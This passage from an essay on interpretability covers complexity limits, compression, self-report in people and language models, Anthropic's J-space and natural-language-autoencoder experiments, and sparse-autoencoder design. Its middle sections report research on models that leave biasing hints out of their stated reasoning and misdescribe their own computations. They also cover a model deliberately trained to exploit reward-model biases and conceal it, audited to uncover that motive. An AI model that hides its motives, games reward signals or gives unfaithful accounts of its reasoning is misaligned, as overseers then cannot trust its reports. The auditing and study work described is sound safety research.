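Rao proves a different kind of limit using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than the model by this measure must disagree with it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

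The theorem is a limited obstacle to explanation, because it guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input that never occurs. It also concerns the complexity of the function a network computes, not the size of the network. If a network with a thousand weights computes the triage rule, that one-line rule explains every verdict without error. An explanation of a single decision only has to hold for similar cases, and Rao shows that on those cases it is, on average, at least as accurate as an explanation of the same length that has to cover all cases.

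The limits are most severe for rules with no pattern, which have no short and accurate explanation. Rao argues that if someone assigns verdicts to patients by tossing coins, any explanation shorter than nearly the full table of verdicts will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the patients. That bound is too strong, because the proof works only for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length, and an explanation half as long as the table could cut the errors to about 11 percent. Trained networks are not patternless, at least not throughout, because a rule without patterns would give them no way to succeed on cases they had never seen.

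*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) goes much further, arguing that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. Cheng reasons that if readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system. Because expert systems have proved weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules exist. But the history of expert systems shows only that the rules people managed to write by hand were weaker. Longer rules, or rules found by other methods, might do better. A model's weights and the arithmetic applied to them are already a finite set of rules, although nobody could read it. It is more plausible that no *short* set of rules would be complete, but even if that is true, we would not know which abilities the rules left out.

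### Lost information and a missing codebook

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have no findings, a quarter have only a fever, an eighth have only a cough and an eighth have only a rash. A clerk sends these four kinds as 0, 10, 110 and 111, which takes 1.75 bits per patient on average instead of the 2 bits needed by a fixed-length code. If patients arrive independently, each digit in the stream is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, as in a series of fair coin tosses. Someone who intercepts the stream can recover every patient's findings exactly with the clerk's table, but learns nothing about the patients without it.

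Good compression tends to make a message look like noise. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses the standard definition of a random string as one with no description shorter than itself. If a compressed message still had a visible pattern, someone could use the pattern to shorten it further, so a perfectly compressed message has none. An efficient code can therefore look like noise because it has no redundancy, even though it still holds the message's contents.

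If the code has dropped the grounds of a decision, studying it further won't recover them, and the observer has to find the chart or an earlier layer. If only the codebook is missing, the observer should look for it. Someone studying a network has an advantage over the interceptor, because they can choose inputs and see what code each one produces. Four well-chosen patients would be enough to reconstruct the clerk's table. A large network has far too many features for such a simple method, but it does have a codebook to find.

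Some entries in the codebook may have no equivalent among human concepts, a possibility that *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) considers. Even a fully cooperative model could report only which inputs activate such an entry, what it resembles and what happens when someone alters it, and these reports might not amount to a translation. An observer could still use them to predict decisions, so the information is not lost in the sense the argument requires.

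Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, assumes that the ease of sharing a ground falls exponentially with the length of the shortest description that others could check. No measurements support this formula, but it allows for grounds that are difficult, though not impossible, to explain.

### Compression as explanation

The argument conflicts less than it seems to with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's statement that "comprehension is compression", because the two concern compression of different things. The one-bit code compresses a patient's five findings into a verdict. The triage rule compresses the table of all 32 verdicts, and it explains them because it is so much shorter than the table. A system can produce the one-bit code without giving anyone the rule.

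Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply Chaitin's idea to sparse autoencoders. They ask how many bits it would take to send someone a network's activations. An autoencoder lets the sender transmit only which dictionary entries are active and how strongly, at a cost of about

(active entries) × (bits per coefficient + log₂ of the dictionary's size)

For one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits per number, the costs per token are:

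| What the sender transmits | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 768 activations | 5,376 |
| 65 active entries from a dictionary of 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry from a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 for the last case, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits that their formula adds. Their conclusion that the sparsest code is not the shortest holds with either figure. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because it reproduces only 93 percent of the variation in the activations while the other two codes are exact. It also omits the bits needed to send the dictionary, which would be an enormous number in the last case.

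The triage example also shows that a sparser code can be longer. With all 32 patients equally likely, entries for fever and for confusion are each active half the time, so an average of one entry is active per patient, and reporting both takes 2 bits. Adding a third entry for the combination, and using the original two only when one finding occurs without the other, lowers the average to 0.75 but raises the length to 2.43 bits, because there are now three entries to report. The extra entry shortens the code only if fever and confusion usually occur together, in which case a doctor might well want a name for the pair.

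An experiment with handwritten digits gave a similar result. Among autoencoders with equal reconstruction error, the sparsest learned something close to whole digits from the training set and the densest learned small fragments. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which can be reused in many digits. Besides brevity, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each entry separately, so that the explanation of several active entries is just their individual explanations combined, and they would consider a shorter code that broke this rule a worse explanation.

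Queloz and Beckmann reject the claim that compression is understanding, calling it the "shadow" of understanding instead. A stenographer could shorten an astronomer's catalogue of planetary positions by abbreviating recurring words, but would be no closer to knowing where Venus will be next month. The shorthand captures regularities in the notation, not the regularities in the planets that laws of motion capture. On their definition, a model compresses data when the model and the data described with its help are together shorter than the raw data. Many different models can pass that test on the same data, so passing it does not show which regularities a system has found.

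They also show how shortening one part of a description can lengthen another. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single operation, written ↑, that means "not both". With L, F and C for low blood pressure, fever and confusion, the triage rule becomes

(L ↑ L) ↑ (F ↑ C)

This is equivalent to "L, or F and C" and uses a smaller vocabulary, but it takes more operations, and few people could see at a glance whom it admits.

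People have reasons to want understanding they can use and pass on. Experts have to show that they deserve trust, and teachers have limited time to convey what they know. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these pressures push human understanding towards a few principles that can be stated. Training that rewards only accurate prediction applies no such pressure, so they expect it to produce "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to communicate.

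## Whether a system can report its own codes

A system can fail to explain a decision even when the basis for it is simple. In the triage system described earlier, an engineer can find the unit that represents fever with confusion, but the part of the system that writes the chart has no connection to that unit. To report information, a system needs a path from where it holds the information to where it produces words, and it must have learned to use that path to answer the question.

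A fluent report about a decision doesn't show that the system can access the codes behind it, because the system could be guessing from what usually causes similar decisions. To test the report, an experimenter must establish the true cause independently, for example by varying an influence at random and measuring its effect over many decisions, or by tracing the steps inside the system. The experimenter can also ask an outsider to guess the cause. If the system's report is no more accurate than the outsider's guess, it isn't evidence of inside knowledge.

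### People's reasons for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

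In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later named products. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent, and eight such cues raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only read about an experiment tended to name the same causes as its participants. They concluded that people often explain themselves with shared theories about what causes what. A report based on such a theory is sometimes correct, even though it doesn't draw on inside knowledge.

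Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that a participant can't see a difference that exists only between groups. Of the 52 people, 21 chose the pair on the far right, and about 13 would have done so if position had no effect. So perhaps 13 of those 21 were correct to deny that position influenced them, but nobody can tell which ones.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 with an experiment in which some of the reasons people gave could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 13 percent of these trials, or at most 26 percent if everyone who later claimed to have suspected something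 is counted. One participant said they liked earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none. Explanations for swapped photographs were about as specific, emotional and confident as explanations for the rest, so none of those qualities is a sign of a true report. But the participants might have known their reasons when they chose and forgotten them by the time they were asked.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon accepted many of these failures but not the general conclusion. They argued that people can report what passes through their attention while they work. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 aloud will say "carry the 2", because that step occupies attention. The position of a pair of stockings may never occupy attention, so people asked about it afterwards may guess. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking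 aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, whereas asking them to explain themselves tended to improve their performance. Thinking aloud therefore doesn't seem to disturb the process, but this doesn't prove that it captures the whole process.

On Ericsson and Simon's account, practice should make a skill harder to report, because practised steps need less attention. Beilock and Carr (2001) found that experienced golfers remembered less than novices about a putt they had just made. The experienced golfers remembered more when they had to use an oddly shaped putter.

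Berry and Broadbent (1984) had people run a simulated sugar factory using a rule the researchers had set. Each month's output depended on twice the number of workers, minus the previous month's output, plus a small random amount. Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Shanks and St. John (1994) pointed out that such questions have to ask for the information people use. Someone who remembers which number of workers succeeded at each level of output can run the factory without knowing the rule. They would fail a test on the rule even if they could report everything they relied on.

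Some tacit knowledge is easy to state once someone finds the words. Professional chick sexers can tell male from female day-old chicks at a glance, and philosophers often cite them as experts who cannot say how they do it. With an expert's help, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) identified a simple cue, the shape of a small bump in a particular place. Brief instructions raised novices' accuracy on photographs of difficult cases from about 60 to 84 percent, while professionals scored 72 percent. Using photographs removed much of the difficulty of handling live chicks quickly, but the results show that a few sentences could convey a large part of the visual skill.

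### Language models that misdescribe their own steps

Language models often fail to report what influenced their answers, as people did in the stockings test. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which option A was always correct. The models became more likely to answer A to new questions, and they wrote out reasoning to support it. Of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned the pattern. Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, but they still left out the influence more often than not. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

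In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, said it added 36 and 59 with the steps inside the model. They traced how its internal features influenced one another during the addition. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 has the right last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

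The model's report was partly right, since the method it described and the one it used both involve the last digits, but the trace showed no carrying step. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* explains that the model learned to describe addition from human texts and learned to do it through a separate process. That is plausible, but the newsletter also concludes that the model has no access to its own method. A wrong answer shows only that the model didn't report its method, though it might still have learned to report it.

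The steps a model actually takes are also hard to establish. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Their account and the two-path account may describe different methods, or similar methods at different levels of detail. Neither resembles the method taught in school, so the schoolbook explanation would be wrong under either account.

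### The reportable part of a language model

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words. Their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, a language model keeps an activation vector for every token of the text. The lens measures how a small change to that vector would alter the model's final activations, both at the same token and at later ones:

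J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. For example, the direction for "fever" tends to make the model say "fever" at some point.

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect in a single context. Suppose a change along one direction raises the score for "fever" by 0.8 in one text and lowers it by 0.8 in another. Its average effect is zero, so the lens leaves it out. A direction that raises the score by 0.3 in both texts has an average effect of 0.3, so the lens includes it.

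These directions form an overcomplete dictionary whose entries are tokens. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these entries. Typically about 25 entries are active at a time, and they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explain. A small change in activations can carry an important fact, so the J-space could hold a larger share of the model's information. Its capacity still seems limited. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at a single layer.

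The J-lens is designed to find effects on words, so its contents should be expected to influence what the model says. A better test is whether information about the same concept outside the J-space has the same influence. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's internal vector for a concept and split it into a J-space part, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped one concept for another using either the J-space part or the remainder, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five likeliest answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

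They also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. When they began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, it tended to say "elephant" even though they had implanted nothing. The claim of an implant was false, but the model had named a concept that was already prominent in the J-space. When they did implant a concept, such as "lightning", the model named it for most of the concepts they tried. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) didn't supply the opening claim, and Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named implanted concepts only about 20 percent of the time at best.

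Besides answers the model is about to give, the J-space can contain intermediate steps toward them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it contained "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time across 50 questions of this kind.

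### What stays outside the reportable part

Other steps bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of similar length and set it different tasks. They then replaced any count in the forties within the J-space with the corresponding count in the sixties:

| Task | Count present in the J-space | Result before the change | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
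| Continue the passage with matching line breaks | No | Breaks at about the right place | Same |
| Give the number of characters in a line | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F | S |

The model used the line length in all three tasks but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it. So a correct answer of 46 doesn't show that the reportable count controls the line breaks. After the change, the model would answer 65 while still breaking lines as if they had about 46 characters.

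Information can also be in the J-space without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared there whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, and made it give Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish. An observer who found "Spanish" in the J-space might wrongly conclude that it caused the Spanish continuation.

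In a companion post, Anthropic lists fluent speech, recall of simple facts and correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space. The boundary is less clear for facts, because suppressing the J-space barely affected scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge but lowered Sonnet 4.5's score well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on a trivia test where the model had to produce the answers itself. According to the paper, nobody can yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

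The lens misses concepts that take several tokens, such as "prompt injection", and cannot show how concepts relate to one another. It finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the model's layers, either because nothing there is reportable or because the lens fails to read what is there.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace. In global workspace theory, the brain makes information reportable by broadcasting it to many processes. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic invited their commentary, and Gurnee and colleagues revised their paper partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is a review of the work, not an independent repeat of the experiments. The evidence about reportability doesn't depend on whether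 the model has any experience, and the paper takes no position on that question.

### Putting activations into words with a second model

Natural language autoencoders bypass the model's own willingness or ability to report. As described earlier, one adapted copy of the model turns an activation vector into a short description, and another copy rebuilds the vector from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start by training both copies on summaries of texts. The describer then writes several descriptions of each vector, and training favours the ones from which the rebuilder gets closest to the original. The score is

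1 − (squared error of the rebuilt vectors ÷ squared error of always guessing the average vector)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The initial training scores about 0.3 to 0.4, roughly half the score of the full method.

To test whether this helps with hidden motives, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training included invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents described a reward-model bias in favour of chocolate. A language model acting as auditor had to discover that exploiting such biases was the common motive behind the odd behaviours.

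According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using the method succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without the method succeeded in under 3 percent, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but not the idea that linked them.

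The describer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it too had learned from the invented documents. If it names the study, that information may come from its own training rather than from the vector. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular vector contains, though it hardly matters to an auditor who wants a lead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describer could infer things that the vector does not encode.

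The rebuilding score can't establish whether a description's claims about the text are true. The score improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the rebuild more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to check individual claims. Claims were more often true when they concerned the text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

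The two copies are unlikely to be communicating through a private code hidden in the wording, because rephrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

The best evidence for a description comes from changing it and observing the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This supports the claim that the reward influenced its choice, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could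 not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also train a model to answer questions about its own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained the correct answers by experiment. In one task, they replaced part of a model's activations with those from a different input and recorded how its output changed. In another, they added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing the hint would change the answer. They then trained language models to predict the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model. These are the percentages of exactly correct predictions:

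| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in roughly half. Training greatly improved these predictions, and the trained model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did. Nisbett and Wilson's participants did no better than outsiders in this kind of comparison.

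Qwen could have this advantage without introspection. It could predict what it would have answered without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again, which would predict its own answer better than another model's. That would be a useful skill, but it would not be a report of how Qwen reached its decision.

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe which inputs activate particular features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels, compared with 70 for Qwen. But an earlier version of Llama and a version trained to follow instructions both scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. A shared internal format therefore seems to matter more than being the same model. The researchers trained a copy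 of Llama-3.1-8B to explain the unchanged original, so even those two were not strictly the same model.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to choose between things such as flats or loans, using weights that the researchers had picked at random for features like natural light and quiet surroundings. The models could report these weights fairly accurately even though nobody had told them the numbers. Training them to report the weights made their reports more accurate, including for decisions that this training did not cover.

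Such training might also change the behaviour it teaches a model to describe. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score on other tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during them. Suppressing the ethical concepts that this training had added to the J-space raised the score to 0.22. Anyone who trains a model to explain itself should therefore check whether its decisions still have the same causes.

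### Sparseness is not what blocks the report

These systems still have much of the information they fail to report. The model that breaks lines at the right place can also state their length when asked. In Li and colleagues' work, the share of exact predictions about replaced activations rose from 5 to 64 percent without any change to the code that the explanations described. The earlier failures therefore reflected missing training or missing connections, and do not show that the code was impossible to put into words. This conclusion does not extend to codes that have discarded the information, as explained earlier.

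Sparseness alone does not prevent a system from reporting a code, since the J-space is sparse, with about 25 entries active from an entire vocabulary. But the lens defines each J-space entry by a word. A sparse code whose entries match no human concept could be much harder to report.

The best support for the claim comes from practised skills. Experienced golfers and the line-breaking model both carry out a routine step without putting it in a form they can report, which may well save effort. But investigators described the cue that chick sexers use, and researchers could measure the line length that guided the model. A system may work faster if it doesn't make its steps reportable, though outsiders can still discover and describe those steps.

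None of these experiments varied how sparse or compact a code was, so they can't show whether more efficient codes are harder to report. To test this directly, experimenters would train several versions of the same network to do a task equally well with codes of different sparseness, and train them all in the same way to explain their decisions. They would then vary the causes of those decisions at random and compare how often each version named the actual cause.

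## Sparse autoencoders

An observer with access to a system's activations can study them directly instead of relying on the system's reports about them. Olshausen and Field's algorithm, which learned a dictionary from photographs, could also learn one from activation vectors, but it has to find the coefficients for each input by repeated adjustment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the same kind of dictionary but computes the coefficients in one pass, which makes it fast enough for the billions of activation vectors a language model produces. Each dictionary entry, together with its coefficient, is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", though a latent may not match a feature the system uses.

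### From an activation vector to a list of latents

Researchers first choose which of the model's activations to train the autoencoder on. The residual stream is the vector a language model computes for each token, and every attention and MLP layer adds its output to it. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream is fitted to everything the earlier layers have accumulated, while one trained on a single layer's output is fitted only to what that layer contributed.

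Researchers then run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vectors at the chosen place. A dictionary cannot learn an entry for something that never occurs in that text. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) first trained dictionaries on ordinary text, then continued training the ones for chat models on those models' own answers to users.

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients f, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation x′:

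f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂f + b₂

The columns of W₂ are the dictionary's directions. There are usually many more of them than there are units, but ReLU sets most coefficients to zero for any one input. Training adjusts both weight matrices and both offsets to minimise

(squared error between x and x′) + λ × (sum of the coefficients)

None of the coefficients is negative, so this is the absolute-value penalty from sparse coding.

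The readout for the triage code that fits five findings into two units is an encoder of this kind. For a patient with only a cough, it gives the cough latent a coefficient of 0.69, because it subtracts 0.309 from every dot product. A decoder that uses the same directions then returns activations of 0.21 and 0.66 instead of 0.31 and 0.95. If the encoder's weights are made 45 percent larger and it subtracts 0.447 instead, the cough coefficient is 1, the other four are 0, and the reconstruction is exact. This is one reason to give the encoder and the decoder separate weights.

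During training, the dictionary's directions must keep a fixed length, as in Olshausen and Field's algorithm. Some latents also stop responding to any input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) periodically reset these dead latents to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A dictionary's reconstruction error is the part of the activation vector that it fails to reproduce. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the rebuilding score described earlier for natural language autoencoders. This measure doesn't account for the fact that the model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. In the triage network, an error that erases low blood pressure makes the network send sick patients home, while an equally large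 error that erases cough does no harm.

A second test replaces the original activations with the reconstruction while the model is running and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. This measure and the variance explained can behave differently. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in dictionaries trained for Qwen3 models, doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

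Results also depend on where in the model the dictionary is applied. McDougall and colleagues found that inserting reconstructions of the residual stream did consistently more damage than inserting those of attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was about the same. A study by He and colleagues found attention outputs the hardest to replace. These results may not conflict, because the He study recorded attention outputs after the attention layer's final linear step, while McDougall and colleagues recorded them before it.

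A high score for variance explained can also be badly misleading. Many language models produce a few enormous activations, often on the first token of a text, and these can make up nearly all of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction in the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variance. Their dictionary reproduced that direction almost perfectly but missed 33 percent of the remaining variance. Because the remainder is only about a thousandth of the total, the dictionary still explained 99.96 percent of the variance.

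One remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active latents, this cut the error outside that direction by up to 34 percent and the damage to the model by up to 44 percent. The problem is milder in some published dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall share.

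Developers can also train for the second test directly. McDougall and colleagues briefly retrained some of their dictionaries with a loss that includes how far the inserted reconstruction shifts the model's predictions. This should favour latents that affect the output, but it also rewards the autoencoder for helping the model predict well, which is not quite the same as describing the model's activations.

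### Shrinkage and the variants that avoid it

The absolute-value penalty shrinks an autoencoder's coefficients, as it did in the circuit of competing units. Suppose that a latent's true coefficient is 1, its direction has length one, and λ is 0.2. A coefficient of a then costs

(1 − a)² + 0.2a

The correct answer, a = 1, gives a loss of 0.20. The loss is lowest at a = 0.9, where the error contributes 0.01 and the penalty 0.18. The penalty likewise subtracts 0.1 from the coefficient of any other latent active on its own. This affects weak latents proportionally more: a coefficient of 1 shrinks by a tenth, a coefficient of 0.2 shrinks by half, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but lets more latents become active.

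A penalty on the *number* of active latents would not have this effect. Suppose each active latent adds 0.2 to the loss whatever its size, while dropping a coefficient adds the square of that coefficient. The autoencoder then drops coefficients below about 0.45 and keeps the rest at full strength. This penalty is hard to train with because a small change to a coefficient usually leaves the count the same, so the penalty provides no signal about which way to adjust the coefficient.

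**Gated** encoders use one computation to determine which latents are active and another to determine how strongly, whereas a ReLU encoder determines both with a single number. The sparseness penalty in a gated encoder applies to the first computation, so it shrinks the strengths much less.

**JumpReLU** encoders give each latent a threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, whereas the triage readout subtracted 0.309 from every value. A patient with only a cough has dot products of 1 for cough and 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, so a threshold of 0.5 gives coefficients of exactly 1 and 0. Training penalises the number of active latents. That number has no usable slope with respect to the thresholds, so training estimates one from values very close to them.

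McDougall and colleagues changed this design in two ways. They penalised the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, which lets the developer choose the number in advance. They also added a penalty for latents that are active too often, because latents that respond to many inputs tend to be slightly harder to interpret. With a strong version of this penalty, no latent was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

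**TopK** encoders have no penalty to shrink the coefficients. They keep the k largest for each input and set the others to zero. But they use the same number of latents for every input, so with k = 1 the triage autoencoder would miss a finding in every patient who has two, and with k = 2 it may report a false second finding for a patient who has only one. The right k can also be hard to guess. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a test on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when k was 20 but only 23.4 percent when k was 50.

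**BatchTopK** encoders share a budget of active latents across a batch of inputs. For example, a batch might contain four patients: one with no findings, one with a cough, one with a rash, and one with both fever and cough. The four largest dot products in the batch belong to the four findings present, so an average budget of one latent per patient is enough. When the autoencoder processes one patient at a time, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison with the rest of the batch.

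A penalty on size causes shrinkage, but it also discourages the use of several latents that partly cancel. With only a count penalty or a fixed k, such latents can reproduce a single direction at no greater penalty than one latent pointing along it. Delisle and Tan found that this made the choice of latents for the dominant direction nearly arbitrary, and that restoring a small size penalty largely removed the problem in GPT-2.

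**Nested** dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries, address the way general latents tend to split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. For example, a latent for rashes might be replaced by several for particular kinds of rash. A nested dictionary must reconstruct the activations using only its first few latents, then using a larger group that includes those, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The first latents have to stay general because they must reconstruct the activations without the others, while later ones can add detail.

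No variant is best on every measure. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but it had mixed results against JumpReLU when the reconstructed activations were inserted into the model Gemma 2 2B.

### What a one-pass encoder gives up

The corrected triage encoder gives exact answers for patients with one finding, but not for those with two. For a patient with fever and cough, the two directions overlap, so each latent picks up part of the other finding. Both coefficients come out at 1.45 instead of 1, and the reconstruction is 45 percent too long. A method that fits the coefficients to this patient alone, with the same dictionary and a penalty of 0.2, gets 0.92 for both because it accounts for the overlap by adjusting them together.

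The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's answer and the best sparse answer. The name comes from training one encoder in advance and reusing it, which spreads the computation over all inputs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder must have this gap whenever there are more features than units and at least two features can be active together, even if a better method could recover every coefficient.

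The proof uses the values the encoder computes before ReLU. A finding on its own must produce the right value in its own latent and zero or less in all the others. When two findings occur together, these values add. The fever latent then gets the right value from fever plus whatever cough contributes, so the total is right only if cough contributes exactly zero. The same is true of every pair, so no finding can affect another finding's latent. This requires N independent directions for N features, but the activations of M units have only M.

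This worst-case result concerns exact recovery of every possible combination. It does not establish how large the errors are on the inputs a model usually receives, and O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier theorems under which a one-pass encoder succeeds on most randomly drawn inputs. When they tested 16 artificial features in 8 units, with 3 features active at a time, solving for each input's coefficients gave an average correlation with the true coefficients more than 10 percent higher than the autoencoder's.

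*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found much greater damage in other artificial data when it compared sparse autoencoders with solving for each input separately as the number of units grew. Once there were enough units for compressed sensing to work, solving for each input recovered the coefficients almost perfectly, while sparse autoencoders stayed at correlations between 0.2 and 0.5. Replacing the encoder with a solver but keeping the autoencoder's dictionary did not close the gap, apparently because training with a poor encoder had produced a poor dictionary.

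Results from language models are more encouraging for the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries that store far fewer numbers than usual. In the most compressed setting, solving for each input's coefficients with the finished dictionary raised the score for recovered model performance by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. This closed much of the gap with larger dictionaries, but it was about 140 times slower, at 13,000 tokens per second against 1.8 million. The test measured how well the reconstruction served the model. It could not check whether the coefficients were right, because the true features of these models are unknown.

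Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder partly for speed, but also because they worried that an iterative method might be "too strong" and recover features that the model's own one-pass layers cannot access. This worry is sensible if the goal is to learn what the model uses. An encoder of the same form as those layers should have roughly the same power. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so an encoder limited to a single weighted sum is too restrictive.

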